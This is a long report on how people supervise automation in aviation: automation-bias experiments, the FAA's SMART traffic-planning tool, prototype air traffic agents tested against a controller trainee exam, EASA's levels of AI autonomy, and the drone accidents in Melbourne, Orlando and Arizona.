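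*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from a computer. They accepted correct advice 94% of the time when it came with a more detailed explanation and 88% of the time when the explanation was less detailed. The extra detail did not improve how often they rejected wrong advice overall. Even with the more detailed explanation, people whose computer was usually right were worse at rejecting its errors than people whose computer was wrong more often.

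### From students to controllers

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments. The participants were students in 14 of them, air force personnel new to the task in one, and experts in three. The experts showed the same trade-off, but three experiments are enough to detect only a large difference between experts and other participants.

Recent work at ENAC, the French civil aviation school, shows how hard it is to improve on earlier experiments. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, from 2026, compared 11 experienced controllers with 10 trainees about to join an operational centre. The experienced group averaged 15 years in the job, but most were now instructors and the rest had moved into research or training. The study examined workload and willingness to use the software, but not who would catch its mistakes. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate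 Information Transfer*, also from 2026, simulated a busy sector with more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once. Participants worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with roughly today's tools, and eight with automation that malfunctioned. The traffic load was realistic, but people in a 1993 experiment took longer than eight minutes to start missing failures.

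Professionals may do better than students because they know what traffic normally looks like and their licences depend on noticing when it looks abnormal. Students who earn course credit have much less at stake. In the study of 495 real conflict alerts, professionals had often acted before the alert came.

Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments understate the problem. The software that Griffiths and colleagues used failed once every 15 minutes on average, often enough to keep anyone suspicious, while a controller may see no failure in a year. In many experiments, failures are also unrelated to the difficulty of the situation. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of advice on avoiding ship collisions, made the advice wrong more often on difficult problems because real automation plausibly behaves that way. People then have to catch the machine's errors in the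 cases they find hardest themselves.

The direction of the main results probably carries over to working controllers, since experienced controllers have shown the same weakness, but the numbers do not. A 12-second delay among students using 80% reliable software is a poor basis for estimating how long a controller would take after a year with software that had never failed. A session of an hour or two with students also can't show how skills fade, which was half of Bainbridge's argument, because students have no controlling skills to lose. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same controllers for years and put an occasional unannounced failure into their simulator training.

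## AI in air traffic control: planning tools and agents that issue instructions

Working controllers are starting to encounter the kind of automation that experiments have mostly tested on students. Since September 2026 the FAA has used AI to recommend changes to flight schedules and routes. In Britain, researchers are testing software agents that tell aircraft when to turn, climb and descend, so far only in simulation.

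Planning tools and agents that issue instructions differ most in how long people have to catch a mistake. If a planning tool sends too many flights towards one sector, staff may have hours to notice, and the controllers there still keep the aircraft apart. If an agent tells an aircraft to climb through another's path, the person supervising the agent may have only a minute or two.

### The FAA's planning tool

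According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, US airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, so clashes between their plans may come to light only when aircraft are at the gate or already flying. SMART, the planning tool it describes, combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where congestion will build and recommends different departure times, routes or orders of arrival.

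Suppose the controllers of one sector can handle 15 aircraft in a quarter of an hour, but airlines have scheduled 19. If flow managers know this the day before, they can ask airlines to delay four departures by ten minutes, rather than having to hold aircraft on the ground or in the air when they discover the problem late. Futurism quoted Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy giving a similar example, in which moving flights by five to ten minutes solves a problem visible 45 days ahead.

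FAA specialists in Washington examine SMART's recommendations and forward them to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to the control facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to adopt them, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). However, Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), reports that local controllers decide. The difference matters because a manager can think about a schedule change for several minutes, while a controller with a full sector has little attention to spare. Either way, SMART reaches at most level 4 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer suggests and a person chooses.

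Several reviewers give less protection than they seem to if each assumes that another has checked properly, and earlier research found that teams are prone to automation bias too. SMART's errors will mostly cause delays and waste fuel. But a bad forecast could overload a sector, and workload was one of the causes of the 2025 Washington collision. The tool's accuracy therefore has some effect on safety, even though the tool never separates aircraft.

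### Nationwide in fifty days

On 22 June 2026, the FAA gave the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years, to Air Space Intelligence, a small American software company. Besides SMART, the contract covers a new data system for the command centre, which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) calls the centre's "technological backbone".

The company already had a similar product, Flyways, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how Flyways suggests routes to the airline's dispatchers, who make the choice. Alaska says it saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The dispatchers were suspicious at first but accepted it when they saw the results. Sceptics doubt that the technology will scale up to the whole country, and the FAA's task is different because it has to share out limited airspace among competitors, not just improve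 one airline's flights.

SMART went into use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. The FAA then added its centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 centres that handle cruising traffic. This was much earlier than the 2028 target for nationwide use given in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out 'actually insane' flight tool* (Willis, 2026). The FAA had also planned a 90-day evaluation, but it made the expansion after 50 days.

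By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each:

time saved = 180 × 10 minutes = 30 hours

fuel saved = 180 × 80 gallons ≈ 14,400 gallons

That is fewer than four flights a day, though the tool covered only part of the country at the time. Alaska Airlines alone operates about 1,500 flights a day. The averages also cover only the rerouted flights. Without a comparison with similar days, they cannot show whether delays fell overall or moved to other flights. The FAA gave The Dallas Morning News one detailed example, a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth, but no information about passenger flights.

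### Support and objections

The FAA argues that it reacts to congestion when it could prevent it. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, complains that none of its facilities has a unified view of the whole national airspace. The controllers' union has supported the idea within limits. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. He added that controllers had lacked a system for managing the airspace before the day begins. He said this five months before anyone used SMART on real traffic, so he was not judging how the FAA introduced it.

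The airlines' trade association welcomed the contract in June. But days before the launch, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026). Other critics argue that SMART will not solve the bigger problems of American air traffic control (Rose, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026).

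On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, had already said that talking with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). On 24 November, two weeks after the national expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system properly. They asked what data the agency had used and what would happen in an outage, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*).

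Their letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. Officials said that SMART was not involved (Associated Press' *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026)). The FAA attributed the stop to a telecommunications failure and said that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good reason to think SMART did not cause the stop, but the question about outages remains, because staff who have come to plan around the tool's forecasts could still be unprepared when the forecasts are unavailable.

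The lawmakers' complaint about SMART is stronger than the fear of collisions that spread on social media at the launch. The FAA may have good test results, but it cut short the period in which it was supposed to gather them and has published little beyond the savings on 180 flights. The fear that SMART will make aircraft collide is hard to reconcile with what the tool does.

### A simulated copy of London's airspace

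Software that separates aircraft needs much more rigorous testing, and that testing cannot be done on passenger flights. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has therefore built a simulated copy of the airspace run by NATS's London centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

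The simulation uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and can also take live data. London's airspace has 32 basic sectors, which NATS combines into 5 to 15 working ones depending on traffic. A researcher chooses which sectors an agent will control. Aircraft outside those sectors follow their recorded paths. When an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulation stops following the recorded path and flies the aircraft in response to the agent's instructions.

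The agent can give much the same instructions as a London controller. It can turn an aircraft, send it straight to a named point, change its height, speed or rate of climb, and transfer it to the next sector. A simple simulated pilot carries out the instructions, and researchers can make this pilot respond late or misunderstand.

Real aircraft also vary in ways a controller cannot see, because their climb depends on weight, weather and the crew's habits. The simulation uses physical equations for each aircraft type and adds variation learned from past flights, so the same instruction can produce a faster or slower climb. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft. An agent that had practised only on perfectly predictable aircraft might do badly with real ones.

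Agents that learn by trial and error need many thousands of hours of practice. The simulation can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so an agent can get 1,000 hours of practice in five hours.

### How Hawk and Falcon choose instructions

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two prototype agents from the project in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Both agents had the same information and could give the same instructions.

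*Hawk* follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, talking to instructors and studying training material. It works through a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an instruction. Its main rules keep aircraft safe and resolve conflicts. It then applies further rules meant to shorten each route and reduce the time an aircraft spends below its cruising height. If two aircraft need to swap heights, for example, Hawk can turn each away from the other's path before one climbs and the other descends.

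*Falcon* starts with a plan for each aircraft, made up of points along its route and a height at each point. An optimisation program produces variations on these plans, scores them, and uses the best to generate the next set. It searches for plans that keep the aircraft safely apart and get them out of the sector efficiently. Every plan must have the aircraft leave at the height agreed with the next sector.

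A controller can recognise Hawk's methods because they came largely from controllers. Falcon may find a shorter route that no instructor would have taught, and it is less likely to handle similar situations in the same orderly way.

### Taking the trainees' exam

Every new NATS controller takes a five-month basic course, which is the first stage of training and comes well before a licence. It includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. The simulated sector is fictional, so Hawk and Falcon were not controlling London's traffic. Their developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the exam exercises were hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

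The team checked that its simulation reproduced these exercises by feeding it instructions that trainees had given on the college's simulators. On average, the aircraft ended up within about a quarter of a nautical mile and 40 feet of where they had flown at the college. Fewer than 8% were far enough off to need checking by hand.

Each agent did three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Candidates must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

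| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (giving effective instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (meeting agreements with other sectors) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

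In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit heights, and its plans seemed short-sighted. Its developers changed the rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in good time. In August every aircraft reached its agreed height.

The grading appears reasonably dependable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some completed by trainees and others by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and they graded agents as consistently as people. At that level, instructors could still disagree about a borderline case, and three exercises are a small sample.

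The exam was also easier for the agents in some respects. They sent instructions through software, so the exam did not test radio speech. The team left out "human factors" such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, so the agents had to follow them but did not have to negotiate them.

### Why Hawk failed on safety

Neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The assessor still counted one unsafe instruction from Hawk, which issued turns only afterwards, and six failures to *ensure* separation. The course teaches trainees to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

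Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other, one at 30,000 feet and the other at 34,000, and will come within five nautical miles of each other in four minutes. The lower one's crew wants to climb to 36,000 feet. The aircraft normally climbs at 2,000 feet per minute but might manage only 1,000 if heavy. The controller can let it climb all the way or stop it at 33,000 feet until the other has passed.

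| Height after four minutes | Told to climb to 36,000 feet | Told to climb to 33,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing at 2,000 feet per minute | 36,000 feet, 2,000 above the other | 33,000 feet, 1,000 below |
| Climbing at 1,000 feet per minute | 34,000 feet, level with the other | 33,000 feet, 1,000 below |

If the climb goes as expected, both instructions work. If it is slow, the first works only if the controller notices and can still reach one of the pilots. With the second, the aircraft would pass safely even if the controller's radio failed, but that option requires another instruction later and a few minutes at a less efficient height.

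The instructors were right to hold the agents to the same standard as trainees. Although a computer does not get distracted by a telephone, and could check the climb every few seconds and correct it, pilots can be slow to respond, frequencies get blocked, and software can stop, as NATS's flight-planning system did in 2023. The standard matters even more if a person is supposed to take over from the agent, because fail-safe instructions leave that person time to work out what is going on.

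### Other agents

The published grades do not include a second round for Falcon. Other agents are in development, including some that learn by trial and error in the simulated airspace, and Carvell and colleagues plan to test more agents with the same exam. They consider ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions. It too relies on hand-made rules of thumb, and it was not in operation when they wrote.

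Hawk's failure is weak evidence about what AI in general can do, because the agent is a set of hand-written rules and its last reported test was in August 2025. The exam will probably stay useful for longer, since developers of any kind of agent can use it as a standard that controllers already accept.

NATS has also tried AI that only monitors. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes a Heathrow trial of Aimee, a system with a 360-degree camera view of the airport. It is meant to assist controllers, who can look in only one direction at a time.

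### How controllers learn where a tool is weak

In *Trustworthy AI*, Rob Procter and Mark Rouncefield (2025) examine how British controllers decide when to trust the tools they already have. They watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked to 12 controllers and to college instructors, usually for about an hour.

The controllers knew when a tool was dependable and when it was not, a pattern Procter and Rouncefield call its "trust contours". One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time, but remembered where its errors had caught him out and watched it more closely there.

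Controllers learn a tool's weak spots partly from their own surprises and partly from one another. British controllers work in *watches*, groups that share shifts, and pass on tips about what a tool is good for. Different watches use the same equipment somewhat differently. A second study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), adds that controllers use their understanding of how a tool works, compare it with other tools when in doubt, and follow their training never to rely on tools alone.

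Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, provided controllers can recognise where it is weak. That is sensible, but their method shows how controllers judge tools, not how often they judge correctly. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment showed that a faulty aid can mislead even experienced controllers. Controllers also need to see a tool make mistakes to learn its weaknesses, so they can learn every shift from a conflict detector that is often wrong but almost nothing from an agent that makes one serious error a year. An update can also change a tool's weaknesses overnight, so what controllers have learned may no longer apply.

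### Advising the controller or controlling the sector

The 2026 study describes two ways of using an agent. In one, the controller runs the sector and the agent recommends actions, which the controller accepts or rejects. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller supervises, stepping in when an action seems wrong. On SESAR's roadmap, the first would be level 1 or 2 and the second around level 3.

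A tool that only recommends instructions gives the controller a reason to keep following the traffic, because nothing happens until the controller acts. The controller may still not think each recommendation through. In a busy hour, accepting the suggestion is the quickest way to get to the next aircraft, which encourages automation bias. Such a tool also saves less work than an agent that issues instructions itself, because somebody still has to consider every instruction.

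A supervised agent could save much more work, which makes it attractive when traffic is growing and controllers are scarce. But the supervisor has to spot a bad instruction among many good ones, then take over a sector whose traffic the agent has arranged. Hawk's tests suggest that bad instructions could be hard to spot, because all seven safety problems occurred while the aircraft remained properly separated. A supervisor looking only at the distances on the radar would have seen nothing wrong.

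Controllers deal with a similar difficulty among themselves. They take shortcuts and leave much unsaid with a familiar, experienced colleague, but are more formal and spell out their intentions with a newcomer. Procter and Rouncefield want agents to be transparent enough for controllers to adjust to them in a similar way. Hawk's recognisable methods might be an advantage here over Falcon's more efficient but less familiar ones, though nobody has yet tested whether supervisors catch more of Hawk's errors.

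The two arrangements also differ in their effect on skill. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their *validation*, the permission to work a particular sector. A controller with an adviser would meet this requirement through normal work. One who supervises an agent might not, unless supervising counts as controlling. If it did count, the controller could stay qualified while rarely separating aircraft, which is the problem Bainbridge described. It would be safer to count only hours of hands-on control, although this would use some of the staff time that the agent was meant to save.

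Hours are a rough measure because fourteen quiet hours at night exercise different abilities from two hours of thunderstorms at midday. When a supervisor has to take over, it will most likely be in conditions like the thunderstorms. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, continued hands-on work and training in the agent's methods and limits. Simulator sessions could add difficult traffic, which a rota cannot guarantee.

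### Europe's categories for AI

On the need for transparency, Procter and Rouncefield cite a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU. The concept paper sorts AI by how much of the work it takes over and how much authority the person keeps:

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
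| 1B | Helps to make decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, alerting a person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

SMART and an advisory agent would both fit EASA's level 1B. An agent that runs a sector while a controller watches would belong in 2B. In EASA's scheme, the division of tasks at 2A is settled beforehand, and the AI helps the person pursue their own goal. At 2B, the person and the AI share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they work, so each must keep track of the other's information and plans.

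The paper therefore advises developers that the AI should explain itself in a form and at a time useful to the user, and monitor whether it is still operating in the conditions it was designed for. It should ask a person to validate a decision where procedures require this. At level 2B, it should also support a shared understanding of the situation.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering levels 1 and 2. These are detailed technical specifications, separate from the general legal duties of human oversight. The requirement to explain decisions will be the hardest to meet in a control room. Controllers may have only seconds to read an explanation. In the earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, extra detail also did not help people overall to reject wrong advice.

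## One supervisor, many drones: light shows and delivery fleets

A busy air traffic controller may have fifteen aircraft to keep apart. The pilot of a light show can launch 500 drones with one command, and delivery companies hope to have a few employees supervise a whole fleet. Nobody can steer that many aircraft, so the drones fly routes that people and software have prepared. The supervisor approves the launch, watches for problems and responds to them by choosing from a short list of commands.

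The drones that crashed at a Melbourne light show in 2023 had a typical list of commands. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, explains what each command did. The pilot could send most of them to one drone or to the whole swarm.

| Command | What the drone does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position and height | Needs enough power to resist the wind |
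| Return to launch | Flies back above the launch site | Drones can collide if many return at once, because they can't see each other |
| Land | Descends where it is | There may be water or people below |
| Manual control | Follows a hand controller | Takes up a pilot's attention |
| Disarm | Stops its motors | Falls |

Every command has a situation in which it makes things worse, so the supervisor has to know what is wrong before choosing one.

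### How many drones can one person supervise?

Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and other roboticists at Brigham Young University developed a simple estimate of *fan-out*, the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively. It uses neglect time, which is how long a drone keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor then needs to put it right.

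fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle 180 ÷ 20 + 1 = 10 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the supervisor has time to deal with nine others before coming back to it.

This supervisor never pauses, and no drone ever waits. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot then at MIT, worked with colleagues on a more realistic version. A drone may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, needs a moment to remember what this one was doing, or has not noticed that it needs help. Adding 20 seconds of waiting to each interaction nearly halves the result:

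180 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 5.5

In simulations that Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, the predicted number of drones one supervisor could handle fell by up to 67% when the time drones spent waiting for the supervisor was included. Most of the delay occurred because the supervisor failed to notice that a drone needed help. Even when the supervisor handled only exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

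The formula also assumes that drones need help at different times. A supervisor can manage ten drones that need help one after another, but if a gust upsets all ten at once, the last one waits three minutes. In Melbourne, more than 400 drones reported errors within about two minutes. At 20 seconds each, the pilot would have needed over two hours to help them all, and their batteries could keep them hovering for 26 minutes at most. Weather, a bad software update or a wrong setting can affect a whole fleet, so the average interval between problems is a poor guide to how many drones may need help at once.

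### Too busy, or too bored

In an experiment Cummings published with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16, they performed significantly worse and lost track of the situation. The results suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. The ten drones in the example above would keep their supervisor busy all the time, while seven would do so 70% of the time.

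In a later experiment by Cummings and colleagues, people spent four hours supervising simulated vehicles that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. But the second-best performer, only 1% behind the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session and did well by periodically switching his attention back to the screen.

That is encouraging for slow problems, such as a delivery route that needs replanning, but it does not help much when a fleet gets into trouble between the supervisor's checks. A company can also give its supervisors more drones to keep them from getting bored, but then they have less spare time when several drones fail at once.

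### Melbourne: the number in the corner of the screen

On the evening of 14 July 2023, 500 drones took off from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands for a show over Victoria Harbour. Each weighed 725 grams, and Damoda, the manufacturer, set a wind limit of 15.6 knots. In the 40 minutes before launch, the crew measured 11 to 14 knots at ground level, with one brief gust of 29. The forecast for a nearby airport was 18 knots with gusts of 28.

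The pilot knew that the wind would probably be stronger higher up and told the copilot so. The copilot answered that it was only gusting and that they just had to get off the ground. The disagreement was awkward because the copilot was also the operator's chief remote pilot, though without the regulator's approval to command a swarm. The harbour authority had closed the water for 15 minutes and refused to move the slot. The company's new chief executive had come to watch. A boat's mast blocked the drones' route, so the pilot spent ten of the last 23 minutes on the phone with a colleague, moving the show with a function the pilot had never used. Nobody measured the wind again in the 13 minutes before launch.

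| Time | The swarm | The pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | | Commands the launch |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones are out of position. Another 78 follow within 30 seconds | Sees the errors |
| 18:31:11 | Starts moving out over the water | |
| 18:31:43 | More than half the drones show errors | Orders a loiter, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | | Orders it again, and it reaches every connected drone |
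| 18:31:55 | One drone is flying away | Has the copilot take control of it and stop its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The control station loses contact with almost 400 drones | |

The control station's software had been estimating the wind speed all along from how far the drones tilted and how fast their motors ran, and it displayed the highest value in the top right-hand corner of the screen. The reading passed the limit within ten seconds of appearing and reached more than twice the limit as the swarm climbed towards the show area, but the software gave no audible or other alert. A software update had added the feature a few months earlier, without formal training, and neither pilot knew it existed.

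The warnings the pilot did see were about individual drones. The software sorted them by urgency and put "out of position" in the lowest category, which pilots were only supposed to monitor unless a drone kept drifting. The first sign that the whole swarm was in trouble was therefore dozens of low-priority messages. More serious errors followed in up to ten drones. The pilot had never seen more than one such error at a time, and the emergency procedure was to send each affected drone home.

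The loiter command was sensible for a swarm that was drifting apart, but the drones could not carry it out. A drone leans into the wind to hold its position, and the further it leans, the less of its thrust holds it up. The logs show motors at full power and tilts of up to 53 degrees, at which only about 60% of the thrust acts upwards. Most of the drones sank into the harbour while still under the loiter command. In all, 427 went into the water, and divers recovered 236.

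An alert could have sounded about half a minute before the swarm left the launch site, and the pilot told investigators that knowing the wind speed would probably have led to ending the show. That is plausible, but half a minute is not long to abandon a show, especially with the chief executive present. Testing the wind with a single drone before launch would have been better. The operator's wind plan allowed this, but in an appendix that the crew did not consult.

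The operator now flies such a test, puts two approved pilots on every show and has set points during the launch when the crew must decide whether to continue. Damoda said a wind alert was technically possible and that it was considering one. The ATSB formally recommended such an alert and stressed in *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) that crews need to know what their software can show them.

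### Orlando: errors made before take-off

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones for a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The weather was calm enough, but the routes were wrong, unlike in Melbourne, where the drones had correct routes that they could not fly. The Orlando drones rose unevenly, collided as they moved into their first picture, and began to fall. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously injured him.

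According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the crew had not sent out the launch file with the final flight paths. Shortly before the show, about five drones had been rejecting launch data. The crew restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults, after which every remaining drone showed green.

The board's final findings, summarised in Orlando radio station WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), add several setup mistakes. The centre of the show was about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths. A correction to the centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators. A turn of that size moves a drone 150 metres from the pivot by about 18 metres.

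The geofence should have limited the damage, but the wrong heading had moved it towards the audience. Sky Elements had also reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the 5-metre setting, which let a stray drone go further before the system reacted.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the actual launch site. It also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The second finding is more useful for preventing another accident. Someone comparing the map on the laptop with the drones on the ground had a chance of catching the error, while someone watching the launch had only seconds to notice it. "All green" meant only that the drones were ready to fly, not that they had the right routes.

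After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish. Pausing them and bringing them home would have taken several steps and sent them across each other's paths, which the pilot judged more dangerous to the audience. The remaining drones landed without further trouble. The decision was defensible, but it depended on those drones having safe routes, which the pilot could hardly have confirmed in the time available.

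Sky Elements now allows more setup time, gives its pilots more training, and has its chief pilot or a second-in-command verify the steps before launch. Accidents still happen at shows elsewhere. In 2026 the Vivid Sydney festival cancelled its drone show after drones fell onto a wharf. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said they landed within metres of people.

### How delivery drones avoid each other

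In a light show, one company plans every drone's flight, and the crew can see and close off the area below. Delivery drones fly over streets and houses, out of the supervisor's sight, and share the airspace with other companies' drones. Software turns a customer's order into a route, and the drone flies to the address, drops the parcel and returns. A person gets involved mainly if the software reports a problem. If the drone loses its radio link, it carries out a preprogrammed response.

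Drone traffic management does much of what a controller does for airliners. Before take-off, the operator's software divides the route into blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. It then looks up other operators' plans nearby and compares the blocks. If one drone has reserved a crossing point at 60 metres from 14:03:00 to 14:03:40, and another would arrive there at 14:03:20, the second operator's software can delay take-off by half a minute or choose another height, and then share its plan. Since 2024 the FAA has allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas in this way, without a controller.

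Sharing flight plans prevents conflicts only between aircraft that take part and keep to their plans. A police helicopter or crop-spraying plane has usually not filed a plan in the system. Drones therefore also need a way to detect other aircraft in flight. They can receive the positions that many aircraft broadcast by ADS-B, or use cameras, radar or other sensors. Receiving broadcasts is cheaper and works at long range, but it misses aircraft without a transmitter.

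A crane doesn't broadcast its position or share a flight plan either.

### Arizona: two drones, one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The first record, NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the board's factual narrative on an independent website, gives this sequence:

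| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves Amazon's delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |

The crane stood about 1.25 miles from the delivery centre. Its operator estimated that it reached 197 feet above the ground, and the drone's planned height was about 200 feet. The operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was looking into it when the second drone struck at about 09:58 (NTSB Reports, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). A battery caught fire on the ground, but nobody was hurt.

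Amazon's crews normally scanned the rooftops each morning and again around midday. A crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand on a route for about five hours before the next one. This crane had been up for nearly two hours. The first drone's track shows that it held its easterly heading until the data stopped and did not turn to avoid the crane.

The second crash is harder to excuse. The first drone took 99 seconds to fly from the delivery centre to the crane. If the second flew the same route at a similar speed, it took off more than seven minutes after the first had stopped sending data. A supervisor could not have known about the crane, but the loss of data was reason enough to keep other drones off the route until someone found the cause. Software could do this automatically, though some parcels would be late whenever a drone had merely lost its signal.

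Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them a day later (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The company said that its review had found no fault in the drones and that it had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The drones may have worked as designed, but if so, the design relied on a person with a twice-daily checklist to detect obstructions that can appear in half an hour.

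In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones on test flights in Oregon shut down their propellers more than 200 feet up because their laser sensors misread rain as the ground. A software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). No supervisor could have reacted in time to save either drone. If Amazon had installed that update across a working fleet, one rain shower could have brought down many drones at once.

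In November 2025, another MK30 clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, causing minor damage. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB chose not to, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The decision is understandable for a damaged cable, but outsiders will learn less about minor failures that could have been serious.

Gunn (2026) reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* that Amazon was nevertheless extending its drone delivery service to nearly 500 US cities in August 2026. According to FLYING, the company aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, or about 1.4 million a day. If Amazon spread them over 12 hours and each kept a drone in the air for ten minutes, some 19,000 drones would be flying at once. At ten drones per supervisor, Amazon would need 1,900 supervisors on duty, which explains why companies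 want a much higher fan-out.

### From the pilot to the company

Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers small drones, makes a certificated remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. As in traditional flying, the pilot normally flies one aircraft at a time, and keeps it in sight. Sky Elements needed a waiver from these rules for its show. Amazon flies as an air carrier, under a different part of the regulations and with an exemption.

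In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The proposal replaces the pilot with two positions, described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An *operations supervisor* is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. *Flight coordinators* oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither needs an FAA pilot certificate.

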